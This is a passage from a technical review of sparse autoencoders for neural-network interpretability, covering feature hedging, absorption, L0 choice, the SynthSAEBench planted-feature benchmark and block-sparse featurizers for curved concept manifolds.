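| Cui and colleagues | almost never more than one | independent features | decoder's weights, no offset |
| Chen and colleagues | a small fixed number | far below $1/\sqrt n$ for every pair | any for uniqueness; decoder's weights and a fixed offset for training |
| Wang and colleagues | at most $m$ | no stated limit, though the result needs one | any function |
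| Nelson and colleagues (agreement only) | at most $k$ | no two latents always together | any with a small error on every input |
| Peng and colleagues | exactly $K$ | each feature sometimes without the other, or parent-child families | any function |

The second theorem of Peng and colleagues seems to contradict Dorrell's finding that parents and children cannot coexist in an optimal dictionary. The results differ because of the penalty. Dorrell's loss penalizes total activity, so moving even a small share of the parent into the child's atom lowers the loss. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents, so a partial move gains nothing because both latents remain active. A complete move would free one latent, but this has little value when $K$ is already large enough for all the features present. Peng and colleagues' assumptions also allow a child to be much stronger than its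 parent, in which case a complete move would require a negative coefficient for the parent.

Composition is absent from Peng and colleagues' result partly because they compare only dictionaries that satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry inequality. A dictionary with $f_1$, $f_2$ and their joint atom cannot satisfy it, because these three are linearly dependent. Ordinary SAE training does not impose this restriction. The recovery guarantee also covers few features. If a feature's frequency falls as the inverse square of its rank, the number it covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, although simulations recovered many more.

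Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the atoms in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, which suggests that widening an SAE does not steadily split everything it has learned. However, a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, so the merged atom $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, which has a similarity of 0.707 with $f_1$, would count as a match for $f_1$. When latents were matched by the correlation of their activity instead, the share with a match was 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

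Peng and colleagues also found parent latents that disappeared and came back as the SAE widened. A latent for texts beginning with "a" became less accurate as latents for longer prefixes took over its inputs, then recovered at the largest sizes. When they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, its accuracy no longer dipped. In this case, splitting came from allowing too few active latents, a setting the researcher chooses.

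## Experiments with planted single-direction features

Recovery theorems describe idealised SAEs, and ordinary training may do better or worse than they suggest. To check, researchers can plant features by choosing a set of directions and generating activations from them. They then train an SAE on the activations alone and compare its latents with the planted features.

### Making and scoring planted data

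The standard recipe builds in the linear representation hypothesis, so every feature is a fixed direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a general version. Each feature has a direction $d_i$ of length 1, a probability $p_i$ of being active and a typical strength. For each sample, a program draws one Gaussian number per feature and activates the feature if its number exceeds a cutoff, which is about 0.25 for a feature with probability 0.4. Correlations among the Gaussian numbers make some features occur together more or less often than chance, without changing how often each one occurs. Active features then receive random nonnegative strengths $c_i$, and the activation is

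$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b ,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. To plant a hierarchy, the program removes a child feature whenever its parent is inactive. It can also keep at most one child per parent, since an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

Explained variance measures reconstruction and requires no knowledge of the planted features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the planted features. It pairs latents with features one to one to maximize their total absolute cosine similarity, then averages the similarity over the pairs. The F1 score measures how closely a latent's firings match its feature's occurrences. It combines precision (the share of the latent's firings on which its feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires).

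These scores can disagree. If a general latent has exactly the right atom but absorption stops it from firing on a fifth of its feature's occurrences, its cosine similarity is 1 and its F1 score is 0.89. A latent with the merged atom $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ that fires exactly when $f_1$ is present has an F1 score of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.71. Even random latents have an MCC above zero, because with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest feature.

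A failure on planted data is stronger evidence than a success. The data are sparse sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, and the experimenter can generate as many samples as training needs. If an SAE fails under these conditions, there is no obvious reason to expect it to succeed on a language model, where the assumptions may not hold. The exception is when the planted data are harder than real activations in some way, for example because their directions overlap more. A success is much weaker evidence because the experimenter chose the number of features, their correlations and their overlap, and nobody knows these values for a real network.

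### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, planted two perpendicular features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs. Ideally the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2, but it did so reliably only when the features were independent.

| Relation between the features | Chance of feature 2 with feature 1 | Chance of feature 2 without feature 1 | Feature 2 in the latent |
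|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Feature 2 only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | positive, about a quarter as large as feature 1 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | negative |

A least-squares calculation accounts for the pattern. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. The atom $d$ and offset $b$ with the lowest squared error are then

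$$d=f_1+\big[P(f_2\mid f_1)-P(f_2\mid \text{no }f_1)\big]\,f_2,\qquad b=P(f_2\mid\text{no }f_1)\,f_2 .$$

The bracket is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and $-0.1$ in the four rows of the table, which gives the right sign each time. In the independent case, the trained offset contained feature 2 at strength 0.2, as the formula predicts. In the hierarchical case, if the encoder may also respond to feature 2, the best share rises from 0.2 to about 0.24, close to the quarter that Chanin and colleagues measured. Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable, the coefficients of correlated variables take on part of its effect.

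The formula also explains why the L1 penalty prevented hedging in only one case. Adding some of feature 2 to the encoder makes the latent fire on inputs that contain only feature 2, which increases the penalty. A hierarchy has no such inputs, and with a negative correlation the encoder subtracts feature 2, so the latent becomes less active.

Chanin and colleagues also calculated the loss of a single-latent SAE for every mixture of a parent and a child feature. When the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, a latent pointing in the parent's true direction has an expected squared error of 0.10. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.07. If the two frequencies are swapped, the best tilt is 40 degrees, which lowers the error from 0.30 to 0.05. Adding an L1 penalty barely changed the best mixture. With two latents, the SAE learned both features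 correctly whether they were positively or negatively correlated, so the missing latent and the correlation together cause hedging.

Hedging can be tested only indirectly in a language model. If existing latents contain part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove this part from them. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, then continued training with and without 64 additional latents. They measured how much of the change in the old atoms lay in the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the result for 64 random directions. The difference was positive at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents and much larger at 4,096 or fewer. L0 had little effect on it. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of the new direction responded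 to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

Random directions are a lenient comparison, however, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Both the new atoms and any drift in the old ones probably tend to align with the high-variance directions, so some overlap above the random level could appear without hedging. The clear decline with width is harder to explain this way.

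### Too few active latents

Mixing can also occur when an SAE has a latent for every feature but allows too few latents to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five directions.

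BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents per input over a batch, so L0 can be a fraction. At an L0 of 1.8, the SAE failed to keep the correct dictionary it started from. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another's features. The component of feature 0 was negative when the correlation was $-0.4$, and there was no mixing when the correlation was zero. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the planted features.

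The larger test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations among them and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also set to 11, it recovered every feature. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent was affected, especially those for common features. Yet at this setting the trained dictionary had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary (4.88).

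Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower error at each L0. Below an L0 of 11, this method would favor a wrong dictionary over a perfect one. Raising L0 later in training may not correct features learned at a low L0. SAEs that began at an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong features, while those that began at 20 and moved down to 11 still learned the correct ones.

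Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove why training leaves the correct dictionary. The theorem covers perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with no offset, whose encoder uses the decoder's atoms. Start from the true dictionary and take an input on which feature $i$, with strength $m_i$, is among the $K$ that the SAE keeps, while feature $j$, with strength $m_j$, is active but left out. The omission adds $m_j^2$ to the squared error. If atom $i$ tilts slightly towards feature $j$, becoming $(f_i+\varepsilon f_j)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, the error from these two features becomes

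$$\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$ this falls by about $2m_im_j\varepsilon$. On inputs where feature $j$ is absent, or where its own latent is active, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum.

In their numerical example, only one latent may be active per input. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1. The true dictionary has an average error of 0.40. Replacing its first atom with a mixture of the two features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the error to 0.154. The incentive to mix features is even stronger if the first atom is kept and the second is changed to $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, because every input can then be reconstructed perfectly with one active latent.

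The theorem does not explain all the results of the five-feature test. It predicts positive mixing whenever one feature is left out while another is kept, even if the two are uncorrelated. The trained SAEs showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the argument extends to the negative case, but strengths are positive, so $m_im_j$ is always positive. The offset, which the theorem leaves out, is a likelier explanation. It can add the average missing amount of feature 0 to every reconstruction, and the atoms of features that rarely occur with feature 0 then have to subtract some of it.

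The theorem implies that the true dictionary is not a local minimum for plain TopK even if $K$ equals the average number of active features, because some inputs contain more than the average. BatchTopK avoids this problem because it limits only the average.

### Choosing L0 by the similarity of the atoms

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms:

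$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)| ,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. If the latents for perpendicular features each take on a share $\gamma_i$ of one common feature, the similarity of atoms $i$ and $j$ rises from zero to $|\gamma_i\gamma_j|$. The researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and looks for the one where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest. In the 50-feature test this was the true value of 11. When the SAE had only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common.

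The measure $c_{\text{dec}}$ can miss some kinds of mixing. It stays at zero if a dictionary merges features 1 and 2 into one atom and features 3 and 4 into another, because the atoms are still perpendicular. It would also be misleading if a network gave related features similar directions, because the true dictionary would have a higher value than one with artificially separated atoms. Small amounts of mixing are hard to detect in a high-dimensional space. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b have an average similarity of about 0.017, and a feature mixed into every atom adds that much only if its share in each is about 0.13.

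For the check on real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a labelled concept from a few latents. On a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the range where $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises steeply. The minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$ was less informative. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it lay somewhere in a wide range of L0 where the curve was almost flat.

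Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using the measure to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, and combining it with other tests. On layer 12, they put the correct L0 at 200 to 250 and note that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Some of those lower values may still be suitable, because a narrower SAE should have a lower L0, as the test with 25 latents showed. Good probing results are also only indirect evidence that an L0 is correct, because a classifier can combine several impure latents into an accurate detector. The best L0 for probing may therefore differ from the one at which the latents match the model's features.

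### Absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

Researchers first described absorption in 2024 using the first letters of words. Spelling gave them a known answer to test against in a real language model, since anyone can check whether a word begins with S. Some latents that seemed to detect a letter did not activate on certain words beginning with it, as in the earlier example of "short".

Hedging and absorption both mix a general feature with a more specific one, but they call for opposite remedies:

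| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | reconstruction error | sparsity penalty |
| Latents available | for only one of the features | for both features |
| Required relation | any correlation | a hierarchy |
| Effect on the general latent | responds partly to the specific feature | turns off when the specific feature is present |
| Wider SAE | less hedging | more absorption |

Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann et al., 2025) reduce absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first 128 latents might have to reconstruct each activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss sums the losses from all these levels. A general latent in the first level can no longer turn off when a specific feature appears, because the latent for that feature may be in a later level, and the first level would then leave the whole activation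 unexplained.

However, the first level is a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues showed this with a parent feature present on 25% of inputs and three children, each present on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder of the parent's latent subtracted the child features, which is absorption. When they trained the parent's latent only to reconstruct activations without the other latents, its encoder added the child features, which is hedging. Giving the inner level a weight of 0.25 in the loss made the two errors nearly cancel, and the latents came close to the planted features.

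Chanin and colleagues could find that weight because they knew the correct answer. They also report that a single weight cannot always balance every child feature. On Gemma-2-2b, they trained SAEs with five levels and gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at sparse probing, avoiding splitting, and a test of whether switching off a concept's latents affects that concept alone. SAEs with more weight on the inner levels did better on a related test, which removes a misleading cue from a classifier, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

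*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used labels as the known answer in a task other than spelling. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier research had found that it relies on the two names and their order. Makelov and colleagues built a labelled dictionary by averaging the activations for each name or order and subtracting the overall average. Some SAEs trained on these sentences were about as useful as this dictionary for changing the model's answer. But the SAEs tended to split what looked like one concept among many latents, which they reproduced in toy models. The method works only for tasks that researchers already understand well enough to label.

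### SynthSAEBench

The tests described so far planted at most 50 features. SynthSAEBench plants 16,384 in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children, at most one of them active at a time, and a child's strength grows with its parent's. The most common features are active hundreds of times as often as the rarest, and weak random correlations link features across the trees. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. SynthSAEBench estimates that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

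Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents, each at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted features best, with F1 scores up to about 0.88, but their reconstructions were poor. At low L0, many Matryoshka latents almost never fired. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results, between the extremes on both reconstruction and recovery. For all five kinds, a higher L0 increased recall and reduced precision.

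Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, reconstructed activations best but had poor MCC and F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the same number of features, which makes the directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for matching pursuit, even though its match to the planted features got worse. This suggests that matching pursuit scored poorly because it used chance overlaps between features to reconstruct activations, much as a flexible regression can fit noise.

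SAEs with an L1 penalty did badly on every measure when the trees were deeper. But when feature strengths varied widely, they recovered directions better than any other type of SAE. Wide variation lowered every SAE's F1 score, because weak activations are hard to tell from interference. Stronger correlations between features slightly improved reconstruction for most SAEs and slightly lowered F1, which is consistent with hedging.

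The activations contain enough information to do better, since classifiers trained on them with labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974. The gap between this and 0.88 somewhat exaggerates the failure of SAEs. The benchmark tuned each classifier's cutoff to maximise its F1 score but counted any SAE latent above zero as active. It also tested the classifiers on the 4,096 most common features and the SAEs on whichever features their latents matched best.

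In another respect, the SAE score is generous because it averages over latents and so does not penalise features that have no latent. The 4,096 latents can cover at most a quarter of the 16,384 features. Korznikov and colleagues reported a recovery rate of 9%, but this is a share of planted features, so it is not comparable with an F1 score of 0.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the SAEs narrower than the planted dictionary because they expect any SAE trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. They conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis. The results show that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis could still be false for real networks, and false assumptions about their features could then add to the failures of training.

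### Fewer dead latents without evidence of recovery

A dead latent never fires, so it cannot represent anything. Latents die because a ReLU or TopK encoder sends no training signal to a latent it sets to zero. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that overlapping atoms make the problem worse because they cause sudden changes in the best sparse code, which a one-pass encoder cannot follow.

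Their remedy combines two ideas from regression, adaptive weights and the elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the lasso. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i|h_i(x)|+\lambda_2\|h(x)\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activity of latent $i$. Each weight $w_i$ depends on a running average of that latent's activity. A latent as active as a reference group of the busiest ones gets a weight of 1, and one with a hundredth of that activity gets a weight of 10, the maximum. Training starts with equal weights, so that useful latents have time to become active.

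In the planted test, 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions shared a common component that gave any two of them a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Exactly 16 atoms were active on each input. Chaudhry and colleagues compared their adaptive SAE with TopK on these data and on two language models:

| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
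|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Planted | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

At an L0 of 16, TopK had only about 24 live latents for the 1,024 planted atoms and used 16 of them on every input, so it cannot have recovered more than a tiny fraction of the features. But Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK without the loss term that researchers usually add to revive dead latents, because they wanted to test whether an SAE could avoid dead latents without such help. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how TopK performs when trained in the usual way.

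The adaptive SAE had about 605 live latents, so at least 419 planted atoms had no latent of their own. The reported scores cover reconstruction, shrinkage, the use of latents and the geometry of the learned dictionary. No score compares the learned atoms with the planted ones, although the planted atoms were available, so it is unknown how many of the remaining planted atoms the SAE recovered.

Live latents may also be near-duplicates. Suppose two latents have the same atom and together need a total activity of 2. If their weights are equal, the L1 penalty is the same however they divide the activity, but the squared penalty is $4\lambda_2$ if only one latent is active and $2\lambda_2$ if they share the activity equally. The squared term therefore favors splitting one feature between two latents, which keeps both alive. On Pythia 70M at an L0 of about 32, the 90th percentile of similarity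 between atoms was 0.63 for the adaptive SAE and 0.33 for TopK, which is consistent with the adaptive SAE having more near-duplicates. On Llama 3.1 8B, TopK had the higher value, but the adaptive SAE reconstructed activations much worse than TopK there.

Chaudhry and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the adaptive penalty selects the right latents without the irrepresentable condition. The proof assumes that each running average converges to the latent's true average activity. Adaptive weights in regression similarly need a good preliminary fit, which an SAE that is still learning its dictionary may not provide. The theorem also concerns which latents are ever used, not which are active on a given input. In its limit, the L1 penalty on the surviving latents disappears, leaving only the squared penalty and the nonnegativity constraint, neither of which reliably picks out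 the few features present in one activation.

The planted data are also an unusual hard case. If every pair of atoms had a cosine similarity of exactly 0.9, the irrepresentable total for 16 active atoms would be 0.993, so only small random differences push some inactive atoms over the limit of 1. Nearly all the overlap comes from the one shared component, and removing it from the activations would leave atoms that are almost perpendicular.

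## Dictionaries that select blocks of directions

In the experiments so far, every planted feature was a single direction. But a network may represent a feature such as the day of the week as a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so an ordinary SAE has to split it among several latents even if training works perfectly. Like the group lasso, block dictionaries select directions in groups, and they leave the coordinates within a selected block free.

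### Why a circular feature needs several directions

Suppose a network places the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, so that each day has the activation

$$\cos\theta\,u_1+\sin\theta\,u_2 ,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular unit directions. If $u_1$ points towards Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both have a coefficient of 0.62 on it, and only the second direction can tell them apart.

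The latents of an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so covering the plane along these two axes takes four latents, two per axis, one for each direction. The average L1 penalty is then about 1.27. Seven latents, one per day, reconstruct the days equally well with only one active at a time, which gives a penalty of 1. The loss is therefore lower with the seven latents, although none of them represents the day of the week as a whole.

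If a feature varies continuously, as the orientation of an edge does, an SAE cannot give every value its own latent. When the values lie on a circle, the atoms are evenly spaced and one latent is active at a time, seven latents leave 6.4% of the variance unexplained and 16 leave 1.3%. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error roughly fourfold, so a wider SAE can keep reducing its error by splitting the feature among more latents.

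A feature can span more directions than it has varying quantities. For example, one angle gives the position on a circle, but the circle spans two directions. One number gives the position along a helix, which spans three.

Researchers call such curved sets concept manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that differed mainly in one concept, such as a temperature, a colour or a day. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the positions in between. But Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly a hope, because nobody has shown that these shapes meet the mathematical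 definition.

An SAE can represent a manifold in at least three ways. In compact capture, the same few latents span the whole manifold and are active at every point on it. In shattering, separate latents cover separate regions. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active in changing combinations. On planted manifolds, a TopK SAE came closest to compact capture with about four active latents. With fewer active latents, it shattered the manifolds, and with many more, it diluted them.

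On Llama they tested five kinds of SAE with an L0 between 64 and 256. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the concept's variance the set explained. The explained variance levelled off only when the set had well over as many latents as the concept had dimensions, a sign of dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Each latent looks interpretable, but anyone reading them one by one would miss that they belong to a single scale.

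### Three ways to select a block

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the single latent with a block of $b$ directions. Their block-sparse featurizers rebuild an activation $x$, written as a row of numbers, as

$$\hat x=\sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g .$$

The rows of $D_g$ are the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates, all of them zero if the block is inactive. The encoder first computes a list $a_g$ of $b$ numbers for each block. Only the length of this list, $\|a_g\|_2$, decides whether the block is active. The three versions are

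$$\begin{aligned}
\text{vanilla:}\quad & a=xW+c, && z=\Pi_k(a),\\
\text{Grassmannian:}\quad & a=\gamma\,xD^\top,\ \ D_gD_g^\top=I, && z=\Pi_k(a),\\
\text{group lasso:}\quad & a=xW+c, && z_g=\Big(1-\frac{\theta_g}{\|a_g\|_2}\Big)_+a_g .
\end{aligned}$$

The vanilla version learns its encoder, $W$ and $c$, separately from the decoder. $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ blocks whose lists of coefficients have the largest norms and sets the others to zero, so it is TopK applied to blocks. The Grassmannian version uses the same rule but requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular unit vectors. Its encoder is the transposed decoder multiplied by one learned number $\gamma$, so $a_g$ contains the coordinates of the activation's projection onto the block, scaled by $\gamma$.

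The group lasso version uses the group soft-threshold, the rule that gave the exact group lasso solution for uncorrelated groups. It reduces the Euclidean norm of each block's list by the threshold $\theta_g$, and a block whose norm is at most $\theta_g$ becomes inactive. Each block has its own learned threshold. The training loss is the squared error, plus the penalty $\lambda\sum_g\|z_g\|_2$ whenever the number of active blocks exceeds a target. Like other one-pass encoders, the group lasso version generally does not solve the penalised problem when blocks overlap.

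All three versions allow negative coordinates. A ReLU would restrict each block to a cone, which cannot contain a circle around the origin. The coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating a block's directions and coordinates together leaves its contribution to $\hat x$ unchanged. At best, the data can determine the subspace a block spans and the position within it, but not its individual directions. Fel and colleagues therefore plot each block along its directions of greatest variation.

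They also prove that counting active blocks is the right penalty if an activation is a sparse sum of points from low-dimensional subspaces plus Gaussian noise, and an active feature is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball within its subspace. Under these assumptions, the most probable code minimises the squared error plus a constant times the number of active blocks. The theorem applies when the dictionary is already known, so it does not show that training will find the right blocks.

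Counting blocks also creates an ambiguity. If two unrelated features have perpendicular directions, one block of two directions can reconstruct either feature alone or both together, and it counts as one active block in each case. Merging two features into one latent of an ordinary SAE would spoil the reconstruction of inputs that contain only one of them. Merging them into a block avoids this problem and frees a place among the $k$ active blocks whenever the two features occur together.

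### Planted curves and surfaces

Fel and colleagues planted 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were single directions, and the other half were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each activation was the sum of four randomly chosen features, with no added noise. To score a featurizer, they matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measured the share of variance in the feature's contribution that the block alone reconstructed.

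The three block featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 of a reference that was given the list of active subspaces. A TopK SAE scored 0.53. For the SAE, the score used only as many latents as the feature had dimensions, such as the best two for a circle. An SAE that spreads a circle over 16 latents would therefore score poorly, even if all 16 together reconstructed it well. The gap shows how widely the SAE spreads each feature over its latents, but not how much information it loses.

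The test also favours block dictionaries because its data come from the model they assume. Two other methods scored higher after Fel and colleagues adapted them to that model. The first assigns each activation to a single region, so it cannot represent a sum of four features. Its score rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when they changed its decoder to add several regions together. The second method's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when they allowed negative coordinates and selected blocks by length.

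In another respect, the test is easy. The planted features have about 237 directions in total, by my count from the recipe, which is fewer than two per dimension of the space. SynthSAEBench planted about 21 features per dimension, so its directions interfered much more.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026) reran the test in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* with 256 blocks of four directions and three random starting points. The vanilla version scored 0.968 and the group lasso version 0.933, but the Grassmannian version only 0.868. Fel and colleagues had tuned the number and size of blocks for each version separately, which may explain the difference. The lower score matters because many of their results on real networks use the Grassmannian version.

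Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, studied the Grassmannian version more closely, without the factor $\gamma$. Their data again contained 64 single directions and 64 curved features, four of them active at a time, and their dictionary had 256 blocks of three directions. In a second dataset, some features tended to occur together. To help the SAE, they also grouped its latents after training by how the latents fired. The table shows the mean share of each feature's variance that was recovered.

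| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped by principal components of their values | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the latents afterwards closed much of the gap when features were independent. It worked less well when features were correlated, because latents from different features then also fired together. Correlation did not affect the block dictionary, but the experiment did not test the conditions in which correlation had caused hedging in earlier tests. Those SAEs had too few latents or too few active at once, whereas the block dictionary had two blocks for every feature and exactly as many active blocks as active features.

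### Blocks also split features

Even in these favourable conditions, some features were divided between two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries from different random starting points. Single directions, spheres, helices and tori nearly always fit in one block, but the other shapes were split in some runs and not in others. Every feature had its own block in at least one run, so all of them could be captured, and the splits came from training.

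Features still split with dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 blocks would have been exactly one per feature. Allowing more blocks to be active made the splitting worse, and every feature split when eight blocks were active for four active features.

When two blocks shared a feature, they were usually almost perpendicular, so each covered some of the feature's dimensions. The latents of an SAE instead cover neighbouring regions of a feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at about the third pass through the data, when their subspaces overlapped about twice as much as expected by chance. The subspaces then became less aligned, possibly because each block learns only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other. Once the two blocks are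 complementary, removing either would increase the error. The researchers say they do not fully understand the process.

As with planted single directions, this failure is more informative than the high average scores because it occurred even though the data, dictionary size and number of active blocks all suited the method.

Their remedy is a selection rule called Tournament Top-K, which stops overlapping blocks from being active together:

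1. After a warm-up of about 16 passes, the rule sorts the blocks by length for each input and accepts the longest.
2. It goes down the list and skips any block whose overlap with an accepted block exceeds 0.1, recording a win for the accepted one.
3. It stops when it has accepted $k$ blocks.
4. If the overlap of two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins excludes the other from then on whenever the two compete.

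Two blocks that share a feature can no longer be selected together, and each learns to reconstruct the whole feature alone. Their overlap then rises past 0.5, and only one of them continues to be selected. On the correlated data, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

The overlap thresholds came from observing pairs of blocks whose true features were known, but in a real network the true features are unknown. The rule also relies on there being little overlap between the subspaces of different features. Random planted subspaces meet this condition, but a network might give "dog" and "labrador" similar directions, and the rule could then suppress one of them even when both are present.

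Blocks of a fixed size cause another problem, because features differ in dimension. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of three directions that each held up to three single-direction features, which counting blocks permits. So they tried a dictionary with 128 blocks of one direction, 38 of two and 90 of three. The larger blocks' lists had greater length, so these blocks filled most of the places and represented single directions as well. Dividing each length by $\sqrt b$, where $b$ is the number of directions in the block, biased the selection toward smaller blocks instead. A one-direction block that points close to the current position on a sphere keeps nearly its full length, while the length of the three-direction block that holds the whole sphere falls by 42%.

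Subtracting a penalty for each direction also failed, as did a version with learned thresholds. The correct assignment of features to blocks would have given a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training did not find it. Once a feature has settled in a block, moving it to another raises the loss for a long time before lowering it. Huang and Zhang had similarly doubted that adjusting the weights could remove the group lasso's bias toward large groups.

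### Evidence from real networks

There is no list of true features for a real network, so Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to transmit the dictionary itself. Block structure shortens the list. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while naming 48 freely chosen latents out of 24,576 takes about 497.

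They applied this measure to DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, which turns each small patch of an image into 768 numbers. To decide how much error to allow, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely. Performance on classification and segmentation hardly fell until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance, but depth estimation required a loss of no more than 10%. With a 20% error allowed, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions when blocks had two to four directions, for every number of blocks and every number of active blocks they tried.

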